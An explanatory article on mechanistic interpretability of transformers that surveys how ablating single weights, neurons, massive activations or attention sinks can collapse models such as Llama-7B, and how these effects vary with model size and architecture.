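# Single components whose removal breaks a transformer, and how this changes with model size

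## What it means to remove one component and break the model

Setting one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Llama-7B to zero makes the model produce gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises from 5.67 to 1,211 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this weight and described it in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they instead deleted 7,000 of the model's other largest weights together, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

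Transformers are the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. To find out what one part of a trained network does, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output or value with something uninformative, and watch what changes. Ablating most parts does little damage, but ablating a few ruins the model. Those few tend to be needed for general text prediction on every input, rather than for one task. They matter to engineers who compress models. They also matter to anyone who infers a part's function from the damage its removal does, because a part needed on every input will look essential to whatever task the researcher tests.

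The expectation that larger models depend less on any single part combines three questions: whether large models contain parts whose removal alone breaks them, how many parts must be removed to break the model, and whether other parts can serve as backups. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a large model might survive any one deletion but fail after three, and still have no backup for those three.

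### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The description below follows the account of the Llama family's design in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026). Qwen and Mistral models closely follow the same design.

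The model first looks up a vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-7B. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer consists of an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each block F updates the stream h in the same way:

h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Blocks can only add to the residual stream, so a large number from an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative. A fault in an early block can therefore reach the output.

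RMSNorm, the normalisation step, rescales the vector to a fixed length before the block reads it. For a vector of d numbers,

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. (A learned scale for each coordinate follows; one can fold it into the next matrix.) The division ties all the coordinates together. Take 4,096 coordinates that all equal 1: normalisation leaves them alone. Now raise one of them to 1,000. The other 4,095 come out at about 0.06, a sixteenth of what they were, though nothing touched them directly.

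Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. How closely a token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the head copies to the later one. The block then joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix. The heads work independently until that last step (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*), so a researcher can turn off one head and leave the others running.

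The feed-forward block works on each token separately, with three matrices:

F(h) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

The gate and up matrices each turn the stream into a longer vector, usually three or four times as long. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each product is a neuron. The down matrix maps the neurons back to the width of the stream. The weight whose removal breaks Llama-7B is in the down matrix of the third layer, at row 3968 and column 7003. It multiplies neuron 7003 and adds the result to coordinate 3968 of the stream. After the last layer, one more normalisation and one more matrix produce the probabilities.

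### What takes the removed part's place

Every ablation replaces a component's output with another value, because the network cannot run with that output missing. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common methods by the replacement they use. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

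The choice of ablation method affects how important a component appears. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on input x into its average μ and a deviation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x), while resample ablation keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the deviation from another input. A component that contributes the same thing on every input therefore looks vital under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation. One would expect to find such components among the model's infrastructure.

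Zero ablation and mean ablation should give similar results when average activations are near zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are tiny, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero. Li and Janson warn that any such replacement value can insert false information as well as delete information, and that later layers may respond badly to a value they never received in training.

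Mean ablation would not change a single weight, because a weight has the same value on every input and so equals its own average. The weight can instead be replaced with the average of its whole matrix. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tried this and got nearly the same results as zeroing, because the matrix average is close to zero.

### Perplexity and nats

For each token of a test text, the model's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Natural logarithms make the unit of loss the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over T tokens:

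perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | earlier tokens) )

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives three reference values for perplexity. It is 1 for a perfect predictor, the vocabulary size for a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and infinity for one that gives the correct token zero probability. Perplexity is one over the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens. In Llama-7B, that mean is about 18% before the deletion and 0.08% after it.

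The deletion raises perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211, which increases the loss by ln(1,211 / 5.67), or about 5.4 nats per token. Removing the 7,000 other weights increases it by 0.07 nats. A tenfold rise in perplexity always adds 2.3 nats, whether from 5 to 50 or from 50 to 500.

Llama-7B chooses among 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 1,211 is still better than uniform guessing; presumably the model still puts more probability on common words than on rare ones. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a perplexity of 42,024 after zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B, not far below that model's vocabulary size of about 50,000. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that silencing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. A model that spread its probability evenly over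 Gemma's 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.5 nats per token. This one has a loss of 50, so it must be confidently wrong, with nearly all its probability on incorrect tokens. Once a model is confidently wrong, the size of its perplexity mostly reflects how extreme its outputs are, and text from a model at 10²¹ need not be any less usable than text from one at 10⁶.

Perplexity mixes confidence with correctness at ordinary values too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that answers two-way questions with accuracy a and constant confidence c. Its average loss is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). A model that is right 90% of the time and 99% confident has a loss of 0.47 nats, while one that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident has a loss of 0.42, so the less accurate model has the better perplexity. Small differences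 in perplexity after an ablation are therefore weak evidence about ability, but loss differences of several nats are much harder to explain by calibration alone.

### When damage counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic ablation can be defined as one that raises perplexity at least tenfold and ruins general text prediction, not just one task. The tenfold threshold, which Qin and colleagues also use, is a convention. They tried stricter values and found that at a hundredfold their search could no longer find a qualifying set in one of their models, Qwen2.5-32B, even after masking 1,000 neurons. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, study models that describe images. They require both a tenfold increase and text that no longer matches the picture. They report a stage of malformed but not yet meaningless output before the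 full collapse, which is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone.

The same Qwen model is a borderline case. Silencing 45 neurons raised its perplexity from 7.40 to 101 on Wikipedia text, a factor of nearly 14, and from 10.98 to 94 on web text, a factor of 8.6. The ablation therefore passes the tenfold test on only one of the two corpora. A perplexity near 100 also doesn't guarantee gibberish, since Qin and colleagues measured 61 on the Wikipedia text for an intact small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If a model still produces usable sentences after a tenfold rise, the damage is severe but not catastrophic.

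OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, where chance is about 25%. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a model can still pick the least improbable of four fixed answers after damage that wrecks free generation. This seems right, and it means that a study reporting only multiple-choice scores could miss a collapse. The case still counts as catastrophic because the definition concerns text prediction.

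A model that loses only one task does not count as broken, even if it loses that task completely. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B chosen for their role in mathematics cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by about 40%, and general ability by about 1%. Mean ablation gave nearly the same result. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed models for finance, found that models pruned with the Wanda method kept much of their skill at classification but largely lost their ability to answer numerical questions. A single overall perplexity figure would not reveal such uneven losses.

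### One component of what?

"A single component" means little until one names the unit, and the units differ enormously in size.

| Unit | What one removal takes out | Number in GPT-2 small | Number in Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar weight | One entry of one matrix | 124 million | 405 billion |
| Neuron | One feed-forward product and all it feeds | 36,864 | about 6.7 million |
| Attention head | One head's output | 144 | 16,128 |
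| Key-value head | The keys and values of every head that shares them | 144 | 1,008 |
| Layer | One attention block and one feed-forward block | 12 | 126 |

The key-value row differs between the models because of grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. In Llama 3.1 405B, sixteen query heads share each set, so deleting one set disables all sixteen.

Some components also contain others. Deleting neuron 7003 in the third layer of Llama-7B removes the effect of all 4,096 weights in its column, including the critical one, and deleting the whole layer removes the neuron too. So when deleting a layer or a neuron breaks the model, the cause may be the loss of a single weight inside it.

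Papers also differ on what counts as a neuron. Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-72B has 80 layers with just under 30,000 feed-forward products in each, or about 2.4 million in all, so they must be counting some smaller unit. Most of their critical neurons are outputs of the down matrix, each of which feeds into one coordinate of the residual stream. Silencing one amounts to deleting a whole row of weights. Sets of neurons need separate treatment, because a set can be critical even when none of its members is critical alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any one of four neurons labelled critical leaves perplexity below 19, but masking all four raises it above 1.5 million.

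One attention head is a smaller share of a larger model, which complicates comparisons across sizes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablates a head in GPT-2 small by zeroing its slice of the joined head outputs just before the output matrix. That removes one head of 144. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 720 heads in GPT-2 large. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128, so one head is a share 112 times smaller than in GPT-2 small. If removing one head hurts the larger model less, the smaller share could be the whole explanation. Removing equal percentages of heads avoids that problem but creates another, since 1% of the heads is one head in GPT-2 small and 161 in Llama 3.1 405B. Percentages are also harder to interpret in looped models, which run the same layers several times. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*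 (2026) counts each application of a head separately, so 5% of applications is not 5% of the parameters.

### Four senses of scale

"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the depth (number of layers), the width (length of the residual-stream vector), or the number of training tokens. The number of parameters in each layer grows roughly with the square of the width, so doubling the width about quadruples it, while doubling the depth only doubles the model's total.

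Greater depth, greater width and longer training might each protect a model from the loss of a component, but in different ways. Extra depth puts more layers after the damage, and those layers might compensate for it. Extra width allows more heads and neurons in the same layer to do the same job. Longer training may change how much the model relies on its existing components.

Models with similar parameter counts can differ in depth, training data and architecture. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers and Qwen3 14B has 40, based on the block counts that Sun and colleagues list. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers of the same width, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. Comparing these two does not isolate the effect of training length, because Llama 3 8B also has a larger vocabulary and uses grouped-query attention. Models within one family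 usually differ in several ways too. For example, OLMo-7B is wider than OLMo-1B and has twice the layers and more than five times the parameters.

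## Massive activations and attention sinks

A few enormous numbers in the residual stream, called massive activations, are the best-studied parts of a transformer that contribute nearly the same thing on every input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found that zeroing four of them ruins a seven-billion-parameter model. Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, and many papers treat the two together, but a model can have one without the other.

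### Definitions

A massive activation is an unusually large value in one coordinate of the residual stream, at one token, after one layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, the successor of the Llama-7B discussed above, the two largest average about 2,600 and −1,500, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Massive activations in this model always occupy coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text has at most four of them. Llama 2 13B has only two, both at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In some other models, such as Mistral 7B, they also occur at words with little meaning of their own, like "and" and "of".

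Unlike a massive activation, an outlier feature is a whole coordinate that is large at many tokens. The usual criterion, which comes from work on compressing models, is a magnitude above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them held massive activations. Zeroing an outlier feature changes the residual stream at every token, whereas zeroing the massive activations changes it at one or two.

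An attention sink is a pattern of attention, so it belongs to a token and a head rather than a token and a coordinate. The name comes from attempts to generate long texts efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens left memory, and that keeping four of them brought it back to normal.

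The standard measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. If A(i, k) is the weight that token i gives to token k, the average attention that token k receives in one head, over a text of T tokens, is

α(k) = (1 / (T − k + 1)) · Σ A(i, k), summed over i from k to T

A head counts as having a sink at the first token if its α(1), usually measured on texts of 64 tokens, exceeds 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.07. By this measure, 92% of the heads in Llama 2 7B have a sink, as do 99% in Llama 3 8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. The threshold is a convention. The percentages tend to fall on longer texts, so figures from different text lengths are not comparable.

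### How massive activations arise and disappear

Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most detailed account of the mechanism. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of the second layer produces the massive activations. Before that block, the tokens that carry them look ordinary.

For the tokens in question, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so each neuron is simply a product of two weighted sums of the block's input, and the whole block becomes quadratic in that input. Write x for the normalised input. Coordinate k of the block's output is then

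F(x)ₖ ≈ xᵀ Sₖ x

where Sₖ is the symmetric part of the matrix

Uₖ = Σᵢ W_down(k, i) · w_gate(i) w_up(i)ᵀ

and w_gate(i) and w_up(i) are the gate and up weights of neuron i. In most coordinates, no single eigenvalue of Sₖ stands out. In the coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue λ dwarfs all the others, which leaves

F(x)ₖ ≈ λ (s · x)²

where s is the matching eigenvector, of length one. The block thus acts as a quadratic amplifier along the single direction s.

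Normalisation gives every input the length √d, so this output equals λ · d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the input and s. In 4,096 dimensions, a token pointing in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096 and so produces an output of about λ, while a perfectly aligned token produces 4,096 times as much. The massive coordinates all have nearly the same s, which explains why they rise together in a fixed ratio. The amplification depends on a few abnormally large entries in the down matrix and on neurons whose gate and up weights are nearly parallel, which therefore each roughly square one weighted sum.

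Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the jump in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. They attribute it to both the learned scale of the normalisation step and the feed-forward weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold that scale into the matrices that follow it, so the two explanations differ less than they seem to.

The amplifier activates only for a token whose vector aligns with s, and the first token's vector nearly always does. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first one attends only to itself. The attention block therefore multiplies its vector by the same fixed matrix in every text, and in early layers this pushes the vector towards s. This happens with almost any first token. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce massive activations when they come first, and the exceptions are mostly rare characters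 that seldom appeared in training. Full stops and line breaks also attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, which has much the same effect.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. Massive activations appeared there, and the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B. In Mistral 7B the share rose only from 4% to 15%, so this restriction cannot fully explain sinks in every model. Changing the position code of the first token's key did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the five models they tested.

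Once massive activations appear, the residual stream carries them forward. Later blocks typically change the same coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so in Llama 2 7B the massive activations stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

Every block in between applies RMSNorm to the residual stream before using it. Two coordinates account for almost all of the vector's length, so the others are close to zero after normalisation. The ratio between the two is also nearly fixed, so the normalised vector is almost the same whichever token has the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens with massive activations differ before the amplifier but point in almost the same direction after it.

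The key of a token with massive activations is a combination of the few rows of the key matrix that correspond to the massive coordinates, and it barely changes from one text to the next. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer in angle to this key than to the other keys. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is unusually short, and that its high attention scores come from its small angle to the queries.

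Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the match score, so a lead of 8 points gives the first token about 3,000 times the weight of any one competitor. With 1,000 such competitors, the first token still gets about three quarters of the attention. Its key depends so heavily on a few numbers that removing one can undo this advantage. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's key largely removed the sink in models that process other media as well as text.

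One or more blocks near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 does this. Presumably the cancellation lets the model make a useful prediction at the first token's position, since the final normalisation would otherwise leave little but the two constants.

### What normalisation does when the values are gone

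A simplified example shows why deleting two numbers can change thousands. The residual stream in this example has 4,096 coordinates. Two are 2,622 and 1,547, the largest magnitudes in one Llama 2 7B hidden state, and the other 4,094 are 0.5. (The real second value is negative, but its sign does not affect the vector's length.) The length is √(2,622² + 1,547² + 4,094 × 0.25), or about 3,045. RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by the square root of 4,096 divided by this length, which is 64/3,045.

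| Stream before normalisation | First large value | Second large value | Each of the other 4,094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (2,622 and 1,547) | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.0105 |
| Both set to typical means (2,557 and 1,507) | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.0108 |
| Both cut to a tenth | 54.8 | 32.3 | 0.105 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Deleting the two values makes each of the others about 95 times larger after normalisation, and together these untouched values now supply the whole input. Replacing the two values with their means changes almost nothing. Even cutting them to a tenth of their size barely changes the two large outputs, because normalisation preserves the ratio between them and they still dominate the total.

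In a real model, the other coordinates differ from token to token. While the massive activations are present, normalisation shrinks those differences almost to nothing, so later blocks receive nearly the same vector at this position in every text. After the deletion, normalisation no longer shrinks the differences, and the vector depends strongly on which token comes first. The later blocks never received such an input at this position during training.

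The keys and values computed from the altered residual stream also differ from those the model normally uses. Heads that used to find one fixed key no longer do, and because attention weights must sum to one, the weight they gave it shifts to other keys. In Llama 2 13B, the deletion directly alters the stream only at the first token, yet the model can no longer predict the rest of the text. The damage must spread through attention, because that is the only way one token affects another.

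### Zero against mean in Llama 2

In both ablations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations only where they first appear (after layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model) and ran the rest of the model as normal. They computed the means from 100 sequences of other text. They measured perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions.

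| Ablation | 7B: perplexity | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of values of about median size did no damage. An infinite perplexity most likely means that the number grew too large for the computer to store. Three of the five question sets offer two options and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would give an average accuracy of about 40%, and both models scored slightly below that. Perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy both became much worse here, unlike in OLMo-7B after its two weights were removed.

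The model therefore depends on the constant, not on any information the values carry about the input. They carry little such information because they vary little between inputs. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in the 7B model averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the largest in the 13B model varies by about 1%. At a typical coordinate, by contrast, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare massive activations to bias terms, the constants that many neural networks add to a layer's output regardless of the input.

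This result does not extend to every model with massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 17 such models, with a special start token at the front of each text. Setting the values to their means was again almost harmless. Zeroing them raised WikiText perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama 2 7B and from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral 7B, but by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and Gemma 3 12B, and only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. In Falcon-7B, perplexity rose tenfold on WikiText, from 10.89 to 109.65, and about sevenfold on web text and books.

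Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. They noticed a weak pattern, with Gemma 7B as an exception. Models tend to degrade most when the values jump within a few layers, stay level and then drop. Falcon-2-11B, whose values climb in several steps through the middle layers, hardly degraded.

One possible reason is that the experiment deletes the massive activations only once. In Llama 2 7B, a single block produces them, and nothing later replaces them. In models where several blocks contribute, the later ones may restore much of what was deleted. If so, some of the harmless results show only that one deletion did not remove the massive activations for long.

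### What sinks do

It seems odd that most of the heads in a capable model should give much of their attention to a token with no relevant content. One explanation is that a sink lets a head do nothing. A head's weights must sum to one even when no token matters to it. If it gives weight a to the sink, its output is

output = a · v_sink + (1 − a) · v_others

where v_sink is the sink's value vector and v_others is the weighted average of the remaining value vectors. As *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out, when v_sink is close to zero the sink works as a volume control. A head that gives it 95% of its attention adds only a twentieth of what it would otherwise add.

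The value vectors fit this account. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B is much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the example they plot, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

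*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) took the attention that heads in Mistral 7B gave to the sink and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the layers tested, this did more damage than zeroing the heads, so a head that adds irrelevant content to the residual stream can be worse than no head. This may partly explain why deleting the massive activations does so much harm in models whose sinks depend on them.

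A small value vector can still contribute to the attention output. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured what the tokens with massive activations contribute to attention outputs in Llama 2 7B, and found nearly the same vector at every receiving token. The heads there seem to add a nonzero constant.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that the same attention pattern can occur when a head outputs almost nothing and when the sink sends a shared update to the tokens that attend to it. The length of the sink's value vector can distinguish the two. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and its output has length at most δ. If the longest value vector has length V, the sink's value vector can be no longer than (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). For a head that gives 95% of its attention to the sink and outputs nothing, this limit is about 5% of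 V. A sink with a value vector of ordinary length must therefore be sending a shared update.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in a large transformer that processes images. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Zeroing those vectors had little effect, but replacing them with ordinary ones was disruptive. Other sinks had full-length value vectors, and removing their contribution did affect the model. It is less clear whether language models contain an appreciable number of the second kind, since these tests used image models and small artificial tasks. Mean ablation can't settle the question, because it preserves a sink's contribution if that contribution is constant, whether it is large or near zero.

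Barbero and colleagues themselves favour a different account, in which sinks limit mixing between tokens. Attention averages information across tokens, and doing this over many layers tends to make the tokens' vectors alike. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token's starting vector can alter another token's final vector. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the products. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in every head, the weights left for other tokens shrink to a fifth, and the contribution of a path with two hops between ordinary tokens shrinks to a twenty-fifth.

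To test the idea, they changed single words in texts given to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", with and without the start token. The effect of the change spread much further without the start token.

The Gemma result fits the view that sinks limit mixing between tokens, but removing the start token may also have damaged the model in ways that have little to do with mixing. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models of about 120 million parameters. Those that always had a start token in first position during training stopped forming sinks when it was missing, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 nats. A comparable model trained without a fixed start token formed its sink at whatever token came first, and adding or omitting the start token hardly changed its loss.

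Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks bias attention towards nearby tokens. They observe that heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens apart from the sink itself, and suggest that the sink absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. In 7-billion-parameter models that they trained, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 13% when the training loss ignored the first 1,024 positions of each text. This is what one would expect if sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts.

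The brake account predicts nearly the opposite, because longer contexts allow more mixing and should require more sinks. Barbero and colleagues did find that sinks were almost absent in small models trained on contexts of 128 tokens and more common with longer ones. They also report stronger sinks in larger models. However, the two experiments changed different things. Barbero and colleagues varied the maximum length. In the larger models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, varying it between 256 and 4,096 tokens made little difference, but whether short contexts counted at all did matter. The models also differed greatly in size and amount of training, so neither result refutes the other account.

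The explanation that a sink lets a head do nothing is compatible with the other two. It describes how a sink works, and the other two are reasons why that would be useful, since a head that adds nothing neither mixes tokens nor brings in distant content.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the brake account to massive activations. It argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. The claim about massive activations is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which normalisation shrinks the sink token's own content to about 0.01 per coordinate, so attention can pass very little of it to other tokens.

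### Whether massive activations cause sinks

Starting at layer 3 of Llama 2 7B, immediately after massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. This order suggests, but does not prove, that the activations cause the concentration. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested this directly in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama 3 8B. At every layer, Li clamped the three coordinates with the largest massive activations in each model to either zero or their median, and clamped three random coordinates as a control.

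| Model | Attention to the first token, before | After clamping | Loss before (nats) | Loss after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama 3 8B, the sink almost disappeared. Tokens' attention to themselves and to the previous token barely changed. The attention that had gone to the sink spread out instead of forming a new sink. In texts of 128 tokens, the entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 4 tokens to one over about 47. The sinks remained in GPT-2 and Pythia. Clamping random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18 nats in any of the models.

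Li concludes that the causal link depends on the architecture. Llama 3 uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the whole of each query and key. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, and handle position differently. The conclusion is plausible, but with only three models it is hard to separate the effect of architecture from other differences. For example, Llama 3 8B is about twenty times the size of Pythia-410m and was trained for far longer. The test used only eight sequences. It also covered only three coordinates per model, so sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia might depend on other coordinates.

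Massive activations may not be the only way to form a sink, even in models like Llama. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back while massive activations were entirely suppressed. Some models trained with altered normalisation also form sinks without massive activations.

Clamping the coordinates in Li's test raised the loss of all three models by far more than 2.3 nats, the increase that corresponds to a tenfold rise in perplexity. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, so losing the sinks cannot explain the damage in those two models, and the clamped coordinates must matter for some other reason. Llama 3 8B did lose its sinks, but it is unclear from this test how much of the damage came from that loss.

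Li's GPT-2 result also looks inconsistent with that of Owen and colleagues, who zeroed GPT-2's massive activations and saw almost no effect. Owen and colleagues changed particular values once, whereas Li held whole coordinates fixed at every token and every layer. The results may differ because Li's clamp prevents later blocks from rebuilding the values, or because it also erases whatever those coordinates carry at ordinary tokens, which may well be useful information. Distinguishing the two explanations would require clamping the coordinates at every layer but only at the first token.

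## Super weights and small sets of critical neurons

A model computes its massive activations anew for every text, but the weights that produce them are fixed. In some models, a single weight is largely responsible for these activations. Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight if removing it raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. Other researchers have since found small sets of neurons that break a model when removed together, including sets in which removing any one neuron alone does not break it.

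### Finding one weight from two spikes

Finding a super weight by deleting weights one at a time would take billions of trials. The method of Yu and colleagues needs only one short prompt and one run of the model for each weight it finds. It relies on the fact that a down matrix computes each output as a sum of products. If X(i, k) is the value of neuron k at token i, and W(j, k) is the weight from that neuron to coordinate j of the residual stream, the output is

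Y(i, j) = Σ X(i, k) · W(j, k), summed over all neurons k

An enormous output could be the sum of thousands of modest terms that happen to share a sign. But if one neuron is also enormous at the same token, a single term probably dominates:

Y(i, j) ≈ X(i, k) · W(j, k)

The position of the output spike then gives the row of the weight, and the position of the input spike gives its column.

Yu and colleagues record the largest input and the largest output of the down matrix in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike in the third layer, the input at neuron 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968. They zero the weight that connects that input to that output, run the model again, and repeat until the largest activations have mostly gone. Most of the models they tested had three such weights or fewer.

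| Model | Layer | Row (stream coordinate) | Column (neuron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 3 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 3 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama-30B | 4, 4, 11 | 5633 | 12817, 17439, 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 2, 3, 8, 25 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 and 5 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 (layer 3), 2723 (layer 5) |

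The rows for the two Llama 2 models, 2533 and 4743, are coordinates that hold massive activations, and the super weights are in the layers where those activations first appear. Except in Phi-3-mini, all the super weights of a model share one row, so several neurons, sometimes in different layers, feed the same coordinate.

A pair of spikes marks a weight only as a candidate, and confirming it requires deleting the weight. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, ran the detection code on several mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into many smaller ones and send each token to only a few of them. The code flags a weight when its input and output spikes both exceed 50. Every model had candidates, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Some spikes appeared only with the demonstration prompt and disappeared in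 an average over 100 varied prompts. After the first deletion, large spikes remained at the input or the output of a down matrix but never at both, so the code found no more candidates. The method can therefore produce false candidates, and it may also miss weights that matter.

To check how much the spikes depend on the text, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B. The same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage. Yu and colleagues list only two of these weights for this model. It isn't known whether deleting any of the other seven would harm the model.

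### Llama-7B without its super weight

Yu and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia and web text, and accuracy on seven tests. Six are multiple-choice, and in the seventh, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage without being given options.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web | Mean accuracy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
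| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
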